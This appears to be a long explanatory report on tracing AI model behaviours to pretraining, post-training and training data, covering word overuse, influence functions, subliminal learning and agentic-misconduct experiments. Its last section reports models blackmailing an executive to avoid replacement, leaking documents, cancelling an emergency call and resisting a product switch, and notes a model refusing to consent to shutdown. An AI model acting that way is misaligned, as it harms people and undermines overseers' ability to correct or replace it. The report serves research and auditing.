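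The experiment may understate the influence of tuning data. To save computing power, the researchers used a less demanding tuning method and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their T5 models scored 0.10 for belief bias after training on Flan, compared with 0.50 for the developers' version. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so the effect of the "base model" includes all three. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in size and design, which makes architecture less likely to be the whole explanation.

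### Do the two findings conflict?

Cheung and colleagues measured what tuning changed within one model family, and they trace the biases they found to tuning. Itzhak and colleagues measured which tuned models resembled each other, and they conclude that pretraining matters most. Both can be right, since biases could appear only after tuning but still differ depending on a model's pretraining.

Itzhak and colleagues measured three biases in the developers' versions of OLMo and T5 before and after tuning. Before tuning, five of the six scores were within 0.04 of zero. Afterwards, all six differed significantly from zero, and the largest was 0.53. The direction of belief bias depended on the base model, but an auditor who only compared scores before and after tuning would attribute nearly all of the bias to tuning.

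To reconcile these results, Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. Their design assumes this, and the scores near zero are weak evidence for or against it, because models that can barely answer multiple-choice questions would score near zero on most tests of bias, whatever tendencies they had. On the knowledge test, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%, when guessing would score about 25%.

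The disagreement is partly unresolved because Itzhak and colleagues tuned their models only on example answers, while chatbots like the one in Cheung and colleagues' study also learn from people's preferences. Nobody has shown that the base model would still matter most after preference training. In Olmo-3-7B, fixed answers became more common during preference training and again in the stage after it.

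Even a pattern that clearly depends on the base model need not be a human one. In the developers' tuned versions, two of the three biases had opposite signs. The certainty effect was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5, and belief bias for valid arguments was −0.32 and 0.50. Both base models learned from large amounts of human writing. If that writing had simply passed on people's biases, both models should have had positive scores. OLMo's negative belief bias persisted when the researchers swapped its tuning data, yet it is the reverse of what people do. **A pattern that follows the base model may therefore still be a model-specific disposition, and an auditor needs a human baseline to find out.**

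### Comparing providers and versions

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release their base models, but an outside auditor can still compare finished models from several companies, or successive versions from one company. If every company's model shows a pattern, a peculiarity of one company's post-training cannot be the whole cause.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) made both comparisons in an audit of 248,400 model responses over 13 months. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same countries.

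The table shows the advantage of an elite university, as the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation.

| Models | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 throughout | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google, a newer model each time | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 and then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
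| Mistral, Large 2411 and then 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The advantage was positive in all 16 runs. Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches, and the advantage held in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that the models share this preference because they learned from similar records of what investors have rewarded.

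That explanation is plausible, but the audit cannot confirm it. The preference could also come from the companies' similar tuning methods, or from the task, since a degree from a selective university may be useful information for an investor. No human investors judged the same pitches. Models from different companies can also share a pattern that humans don't, as with the lean towards "no" in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

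In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report another shared habit. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba chose the first option in a list of answers 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the three models' similar bias profiles reflect their architecture. They also compared the internal signals that accompany biased answers and found almost no similarity between models. This is weak evidence that the models work differently, because separately trained networks usually arrange their internal signals differently even when they do the same thing.

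Comparisons between versions need similar care. Mistral's score more than doubled in a year because the newer model's investments varied much less, even though the gap in euros fell from about 24,000 to 20,000. DeepSeek's preference shifted mainly from how much it invested to how often. The older model funded elite founders only slightly more often than others but gave them about €30,000 more when it did. The newer one funded them 33 percentage points more often, and the difference in amount shrank to about €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have concluded that the preference was disappearing.

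A model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in both years, and the overall pattern of nine effects changed significantly. For example, an advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. The drop in the elite-university advantage was not significant in the stricter test, which treated the 36 founder names as the independent units. The cause is unknown, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect the output of an unchanged model.

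Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a larger change than GPT-4.1's score showed in a year. An auditor should test each version of a model more than once before attributing a difference between versions to training. Newer versions also do not reliably move towards human behavior, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto found for judgments about self-driving cars.

An auditor also has to record exactly which model answered. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, requested a fixed, dated version where possible, but only five models had one. For the rest, it saved the model name returned with each response, and a system fingerprint when the developer supplied one.

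### What can an outside auditor do without the base model?

When a closed model's base version is unavailable, the most useful substitute is an open model with the same pattern. Cheung and colleagues could not test the base versions of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, but chat-tuned Llama 3.1 shared their biases and had a base version available. Llama's training history is evidence about the closed models only by analogy. The analogy is stronger if several open model families show the same pattern and if the same changes to the task affect it in both open and closed models.

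An auditor can also test whether the pattern survives a change of scenario. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tuned model's most persistent answers matched the base model's favorite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the least persistent. Anyone can run this test on a closed model, as the researchers did with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But they established the link with pretraining only in Olmo, and even there more than a third of the most persistent answers differed from the base model's favorite. Persistence can therefore make it more likely that a pattern came from pretraining, but doesn't prove that it did.

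Release history may help narrow down when a pattern appeared. Goblin metaphors became noticeable in OpenAI's models with GPT-5.1, which gave investigators a period to examine. But the release date alone cannot identify the training stage, because an outsider usually doesn't know whether a release has a new base model or only new post-training. The developer knows, and can run the auditor's test on the base model and each later version without releasing any of them. An auditor should ask for those scores, along with the prompts and the number of training seeds used.

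An outside auditor might find that a closed model softens insults in every kind of scene, and that three open models soften them strongly only after chat tuning. The auditor could then report that post-training is the likely source. Without evidence about the training data, the auditor could not tell whether the cause was a safety rule, the example answers or the raters' taste.

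## Can a pattern be traced to particular training data?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show when the model began to soften insults, but an auditor has to examine the training data to find out why. Auditors can do this in four main ways, and the ones that give stronger evidence also need more access.

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
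| Counting the pattern in the corpus | Whether the training text has the pattern as often as the model's output does | The training text, or text like it | The tastes of raters, and text that matters despite being rare |
| Searching for matching text | Where the model may have read a phrase | All the training text, with an index | Reworded sources, and anything the model leaves out |
| Estimating influence | Which examples probably pushed the model towards the pattern | The training text, the weights and a lot of computing power | Stages of training that the estimate does not cover |
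| Changing the data and retraining | Whether the data makes a difference to the pattern | The training text and the means to train the model again | Other data that could produce the same pattern |

Chatbots' heavy use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" illustrates these methods well, because researchers have looked for its source in both human writing and human preferences.

### Counting the pattern

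In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and listed 50 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. This excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. One was "delves", which had risen in PubMed from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words.

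If ChatGPT simply got these words from its training data, they should be common in the kinds of text it was probably trained on. The table shows how often three of them appear per million words.

| Text | "delves" | "intricate" | "underscores" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 | 183.2 | 163.0 | 60.4 |
| Abstracts by GPT-4o-mini | 23.0 | 316.1 | 1,048.9 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
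| Abstracts of scientific preprints | 3.2 | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| News and transcripts | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

None of the human collections comes close to ChatGPT's rates. Juzek and Ward also checked a popular theory that "delve" is common in Nigerian English, and found no sign that the 21 words are especially common in any national variety of English. That check is weak because most of the samples contained only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delves" might not appear at all.

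OpenAI does not publish its training data, so these collections are stand-ins. A word that is rare overall could still be common in one kind of text, such as promotional summaries of research, and a model might imitate that kind when someone asks it for an abstract. But "underscores" became 17 times as common from one OpenAI model to the next, while "delves" became much rarer. Human writing is unlikely to have changed that much between the two models, so some later step in training is a more likely cause.

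### Searching for matching text

Besides counting how often a word appears in the training data, an auditor may also want to see the documents that contain it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds these documents for the OLMo models, whose developer publishes their training data. The program searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data.

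The program uses an index that lists every position in the training data, alphabetized by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each position in a model's answer, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps those that are long and unusual, and displays up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, a model's Tolkien-style story contained "I'm going on an adventure", and the program found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits.

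Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes. The model might have written the same sentence without being trained on that piece of fan fiction. OLMoTrace can also miss a true source, because it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that changing the names in a piece of copied code leaves only short matching fragments, which many documents share. After such renaming, OLMoTrace ranked the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens much lower than a rival method did.

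A search of the training data for "delves into" would find many documents, but none would explain why a model uses the phrase so often. Searching is even less useful for softened insults, because a model that learned to soften them from thousands of subtitles will usually write a new mild sentence that matches no subtitle. If the model leaves the insult out, there is nothing to search for.

### Estimating influence

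An auditor would ideally remove one training example, train the model again and see whether its behavior changed, then repeat this for every other example. Influence functions estimate the result without any retraining. In the form that Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the estimate for removing one example is

change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) × *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

Here *f* is a number that measures the behavior, such as how strongly the model prefers a mild translation of an insult to a faithful one. *N* is the number of training examples. *g* describes how the model's penalty on the example would change if each weight increased slightly, and *q* describes how *f* would change. *H* measures how steeply the average penalty rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The steeper the rise, the less the weights would move if the example were removed from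 training.

Suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, with *H* = 4, *q* = 3 and, for one of the examples, *g* = −2. Because *g* is negative, a higher weight lowers the penalty on that example, so training on it pushed the weight up. Without it, the weight would fall by 2 / (100 × 4) = 0.005, and the preference for mild translations would fall by 3 × 0.005 = 0.015, so the example made the softening slightly stronger.

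Real models have billions of weights, and calculating *H* exactly would mean measuring how every pair of them interacts. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that made the method practical for models of up to 52 billion weights. In one test, an assistant had refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages mostly shared words with this answer, such as a passage about bishops in colonial America that contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages shared the answer's theme. They included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

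A text search would have missed both passages, since they share few words with the answer. But the calculation covered only pretraining, though the assistant had also been fine-tuned, and the researchers could search only part of the pretraining text. They also found that influence is usually spread over many passages. So an auditor could not conclude from these results that the model resists shutdown because of Hal.

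The estimates can also be wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) finds that influence functions perform poorly across a range of tasks, and suggests that earlier successes came more from the choice of examples than from accurate calculation. An auditor should use the estimates to decide which data to test.

### Changing the data and retraining

Dai and colleagues tested their estimates. They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and looked for the sentences from which the models had learned 15 points of English grammar. One point was that "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and the same sentence ending in "herself" is not. For each point, they set aside every sentence that used the construction itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained the models again from the same starting weights.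 For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length with similarly common words.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more in all five models and for all 15 points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing them also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test. The estimates therefore identified data that affected accuracy, at least in models with only 67 million weights.

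Most of that data did not contain the pattern it supported. Sentences that used the construction made up at most about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than a fifth for 14 of the 15 points. Five constructions were common enough for the researchers to remove 60,000 direct examples instead, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones did.

If a developer removes examples of a behavior from the training data and the retrained model still shows it, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the developer deletes every softened insult and finds that the retrained model still softens insults. The model may have learned to do so from text that contains no softened insults, such as customer-service emails or school textbooks. The result is clearer if the behavior disappears, provided that the developer also tests the removal of a random set of the same size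 and repeats the training with several seeds.

Few auditors can retrain a large model from scratch. Changing only the tuning data takes far less compute, and Li and colleagues did this to trace literal translation to unnatural training examples. Another option that takes less compute is to train a finished model further on the suspect data. If the pattern appears, the data can produce it, but the original model may still have acquired it another way.

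### Did human raters teach models to "delve"?

The corpus counts made pretraining text an unlikely source of the excess, so Juzek and Ward turned to post-training. In their 2024 study, they measured how unexpected the human and ChatGPT abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. The two sets were almost equally unexpected to the base model, scoring 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to the chat-tuned model, scoring 0.89 against 1.05 for the human ones. This suggests that chat tuning favors ChatGPT's style, although the two sets differ in more than the 21 overused words.

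A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared text written by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B. Each model received the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and continued them. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used all but one of these more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. The largest increase was for "nuanced", at 8,342%, but that figure is imprecise because the base model had used the word only once or twice. The list also includes accidental entries such as "radar", which was a subject of several abstracts and which the tuned model mentioned more often.

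The tuned model had learned from example answers as well as from people's preferences, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer texts with these words. In their first attempt, in the 2024 study, 201 people in India chose between pairs of abstracts and showed no overall preference for those with the words. Participants disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. The researchers had also made ChatGPT include particular words, which probably made some of the abstracts worse.

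For the 2025 experiment, researchers had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded those containing any of the 21 notorious words. They then chose 30 pairs of about equal length in which one version had many more of the words the tuned model favors. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half failed checks for attention or speed, and the remaining 213 gave 4,039 ratings. They chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

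The 52.4% preference is significant on a standard test, but that test assumes the ratings are independent, and each person gave about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this and report a highly significant result. However, that result shows only that the preference differs from zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", people chose it 46.6% of the time, although no word had increased more.

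The evidence that raters caused the excess is therefore suggestive at best. Even a small preference could have a large effect, though, because training can magnify it. Llama 3 used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. If this training reached its goal exactly, the model's odds of writing one answer rather than the other would change as follows:

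new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Here *p* is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds by about 2.6, and a 60% preference would multiply them by about 58. Actual training falls short of this ideal, but a preference too slight for any rater to notice could still become a conspicuous habit in the model.

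Raters can also prefer wording they would never use. They choose between answers they didn't write, often quickly and on unfamiliar subjects. Juzek and Ward suggest that a rushed rater may take a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality because vocabulary is easier to judge than content. Raters may also differ in age, country and profession from the scientists whose abstracts serve as the human baseline.

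**A pattern can therefore come from people and still be absent from human writing.** Such a pattern would belong in the lower left cell of the opening section's table, which is for things a model learned from people who don't do them. Softened insults could have the same kind of origin, so a human baseline may need to include what raters choose as well as what people write.

A developer could test the "delve" case more decisively by balancing the preference data so that preferred and rejected answers contained the suspect words equally often, then retraining the model and counting those words in its output. Neither of Juzek and Ward's studies did this.

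### Predicting a pattern from the data

If data causes a pattern, it should be possible to predict the pattern from the data before training. Chen and colleagues tested this with the fine-tuning experiments described in the opening section. A forecaster estimated the probability that a given dataset would make a given model worse in a particular way, such as more sycophantic.

They scored forecasts by how often a case with the problem received a higher probability than a case without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Leading models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more elaborate system scored 0.80, even though it was forecasting for stronger models than those it had learned from. In this system, one model investigates the dataset and writes a report. Another step rates how consistently the data encourages the problem and how strongly it encourages misbehavior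 of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the problem usually is and how often the model already shows it.

The formula relies almost entirely on one of the two ratings, the one for misbehavior of any kind. The system is therefore better at recognizing generally harmful data than at linking a dataset to a specific habit, as an auditor tracing a pattern would need to do.

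Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. On multiple-choice questions, four models trained on the filtered data misbehaved less than the same models trained on all of it. The filtering had mixed results compared with removing the same number of examples at random.

They then audited one of the models, GPT-4.1, with Petri, and the benefit of filtering was no longer clear. Training increased the misbehavior score by 0.09 with the filtered data and by 0.13 with the full data, with overlapping margins of error. This may be because the forecaster had learned to predict multiple-choice answers, not conversations. An auditor who flags a pattern in conversations should therefore also use conversations to check whether changing the data removes it.

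### When the source is another model

In the example from the opening section, a Llama model began to flatter after training on conversations full of flattery, and someone reading those conversations could have spotted the cause. But developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that never mentions the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

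*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In one test with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

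Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a student model can acquire a preference for cats by training on numbers written by a teacher model that was instructed to love cats. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns to match those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which makes it favor cats too. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

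The connection between cats and certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so another model normally wouldn't share it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must therefore start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also says the effect requires a shared base model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to this condition. They trained many small Pythia models on number lists and compared each with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many of these models preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the size of the effect in those models.

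| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base is therefore a strong advantage when the student learns from the teacher's text. Some developers instead train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student were the same model.

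How often this happens in commercial training is uncertain. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. It usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing, and it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Most of the experiments concern favorite animals, and a habit like softening insults might not transfer the same way.

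If it did, searching the training text for softened insults would find nothing, because the text might consist entirely of numbers or code. Counting could reveal that some numbers were unusually common. In the Pythia models, random lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. But the auditor couldn't tell what those numbers were associated with in that particular model.

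An auditor should therefore ask which models wrote the training data and whether any of them share a base with the model under test. Testing those models for the pattern helps, but the strength of a teacher model's preference doesn't fully predict how much of it the student acquires. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers documents that stated the preference at the beginning, and gave other teachers documents that stated it at the end. Both groups became about equally biased, but the first group passed on much less of the bias.

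The controls in these experiments provide a more reliable test. A developer can train a second student on the same kind of data from a version of the teacher that doesn't soften insults. If only the first student softens them, the habit came from the teacher, and the auditor then has to find out where the teacher got it.

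## What can be said of blackmail and other misconduct by AI agents?

The best-known finding about misconduct by AI agents (models that use tools such as email to do a job with little supervision) concerns blackmail. It has no human baseline because researchers cannot tempt people into real blackmail, although they can hire subtitlers to find out how people handle insults. Experiments have shown much more about when agents misbehave in tests than about why they do.

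### The 2025 experiments

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played Alex, an AI that read the company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then read emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook, and that Johnson was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, but Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs.

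The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. In one version, the model faced replacement by a system with the same goals as its own. In another, it was safe from replacement, but its goals conflicted with the company's direction, and a rival firm asked it for confidential blueprints. The table shows how often some of the models misbehaved.

| Model | Blackmail, under both pressures | Blackmail, under threat of replacement only | Leaking, with a conflict of goals only |
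|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked documents, in one run out of 100. The pressures therefore caused the misconduct in these scenarios, but this comparison does not show why.

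The percentages do not estimate how often agents blackmail people in real use. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and they removed the alternatives by writing emails in which colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and the chief executive could not be reached. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such misconduct in real use.

### The 2026 retest

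Independent researchers reran the experiment in 2026 on 22 models from nine developers. They also tested ten of the models on two other scenarios from the 2025 study. One was the leak. In the other, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can leave him to die by canceling the emergency call. The table gives some of the results under the standard instructions.

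| Model | Blackmail | Leaking | Cancelling the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also never blackmailed anyone. Unlike older models, the recent OpenAI and Anthropic models kept their low scores even when the instructions allowed any strategy or promised that no human would review their actions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 91% of runs, compared with 80% in 2025, so a gap of about ten points between the two studies may only reflect differences in how the researchers ran and scored the test.

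### What the variation implies

Developers keep most of their training data secret, but the leading models learn from much the same public human writing. Their blackmail rates still run from 0% to 99%, so something other than that writing must account for most of the difference, and post-training is the obvious candidate. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 96% with Claude Opus 4 to zero with Opus 4.6, while the rate for DeepSeek's rose from 72% to 99% over four models.

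Human text could still be the original source. Every base model might acquire a tendency to blackmail from its pretraining text, and only some developers might train it away. An auditor would need the base models to check this. Several of the developers publish theirs, but Anthropic and OpenAI, whose recent models scored near zero, do not release the base models behind their leading models.

A low score can also have different causes. The retest attributes the absence of blackmail by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, to its inability to carry out a coherent plan. Leaking a document takes less planning, and the model did that in about half its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, described the scenario as a test or an attempt at manipulation before declining. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the scenario, which has been public since 2025.

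Developers can also train a model on scenarios like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like this one. Sonnet 4.5 then hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has scored zero for blackmail. The later models' scores are better evidence of a general change than Haiku 4.5's, because Haiku 4.5 had trained on dilemmas so close to the test.

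### Four explanations

Four explanations of the blackmail are in circulation, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies what people would do | People in Alex's position would blackmail Johnson about as often, and the same pressures would affect them | No human results for this scenario |
| The model copies fiction about AI | Changing the stories about AI in the training text would change the behavior | Changing text about AI does change it, but no experiment has removed the fiction alone |
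| The model plays along with a contrived test | Blackmail would become rare once the hints were gone | It did in one small test, though other resistance remained |
| The model has a disposition of its own | Misconduct would recur in many settings, including ordinary ones | It recurs under many goals, but at very different rates, and mostly in artificial settings |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model that plays along with a story may get its idea of the plot from the fiction people have written about AI. To combine the explanations, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a blackmailing Alex could be a character that the model learned from the training text and that post-training failed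 to replace.

If that character came from stories about rogue computers, the model would have learned from human writing to do something that comparable people may not do. Its behavior would then count as a model-specific disposition, like that of the models that reported their employer over sugar in candy.

### Would people do the same?

Some critics object that the scenario makes blackmail so attractive that many sane people would resort to it. They compare it to the trolley problem, in which diverting a trolley to save five lives does not show that someone is inclined to murder. Researchers could test how people would behave in the blackmail scenario, but no published study appears to have put them in Alex's position. Anthropic notes that employees rarely turn against their employers, but that describes ordinary working life. Few employees ever have an hour to save themselves and a compromising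 email about the person responsible.

Anyone who built this baseline would first have to decide what the human equivalent of replacement is. It could be losing a job or dying, and many more participants might consider blackmail justified if they faced death. Neither choice is neutral, so the auditor would have to run both versions and report both rates. The participants would also know that Johnson was fictional, and FeldmanHall's experiment with electric shocks suggests that people can behave worse in real situations than they expect to.

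The nearest real comparison is a study of cheating that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarizes the results. In one task, someone sees a die roll and reports the result, and reporting a higher number pays more. In the other, someone reports earned income for tax and gains by understating it. Participants wrote instructions for an agent to do the task for them, and the researchers gave these instructions to both other people and language models. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the writer of the instructions wanted.

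| Instructions and task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instructions | over 96% | over 96% |
| Fully dishonest instructions, die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Fully dishonest instructions, tax | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 followed dishonest instructions a little over twice as often as people did in both tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. The researchers think that cheating causes people moral discomfort that machines don't have. More than half of the people refused to cheat, even though refusing could cost them bonus money.

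This is an amplification of obedience. The models in the cheating study did what someone told them to do, while the models in the blackmail study acted against the company they worked for. An agent could easily do one and not the other, so the 42% doesn't indicate how many people would blackmail Johnson. The cheating study also used models that are now old, and its stakes were small.

The study suggests that an agent's misconduct may also come from the person who gives it a goal. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but when they could only set a machine's priorities on a scale from accuracy to profit, more than 84% chose a setting that led to cheating. An auditor who looked only at the machine's report would miss the person's part in the cheating.

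People and models may also respond similarly to being watched. According to the institute's summary, people find it easier to break rules when nobody is looking. In the 2026 retest, GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 71% of runs when its instructions said a compliance team would review its actions, and in 95% when they said nobody would. But mentioning a compliance team also implies that there are rules to follow, so the model may have been responding to that rather than to being watched. For DeepSeek V3.2, the notice made almost no difference (94% against 98%).

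### Does the scenario invite blackmail?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticizes research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Enthusiasts collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed recordings of Nim's lessons and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

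Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in the blackmail scenario, because its designers blocked the other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that many studies of scheming lack a hypothesis and suitable control conditions. Researchers often implicitly compare the model with a system that behaves perfectly, but every system sometimes lapses through random variation or mistakes. In one study, for example, researchers counted an unexpected chess move as possible cheating, when it could have been a bad move.

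They also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, then wavering between an order to shut down and an order to finish a task would look less sinister. This control would help with shutdown experiments, but it would be less useful for explaining why models chose blackmail, because a conflict over desserts gives a model no reason to threaten anyone.

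In the 2025 study's control condition, which had no pressure, no model blackmailed anyone. Models therefore don't blackmail whenever they find a secret, but they may still have done so under pressure because the story seemed to lead there. Anthropic itself raises this possibility, calling it "Chekhov's gun" after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must eventually go off. The prompt put the affair, the deadline and the executive close together, and a model trained on many stories might predict that they would be connected.

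A critic of the study tried to remove such hints by rewriting the scenario as a routine business decision, in which a company moved one of its products from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. Opus 4 then resorted to blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change in only about half. In the others it resisted, for instance by telling colleagues about the affair or inventing technical dangers. The critic next deleted an instruction for the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and Opus 4 did not resist in any of ten runs of one version. Deleting the same instruction from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

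These small samples from one model suggest that an innocent-looking sentence can produce much of the behavior, but that no single sentence explains all of it.

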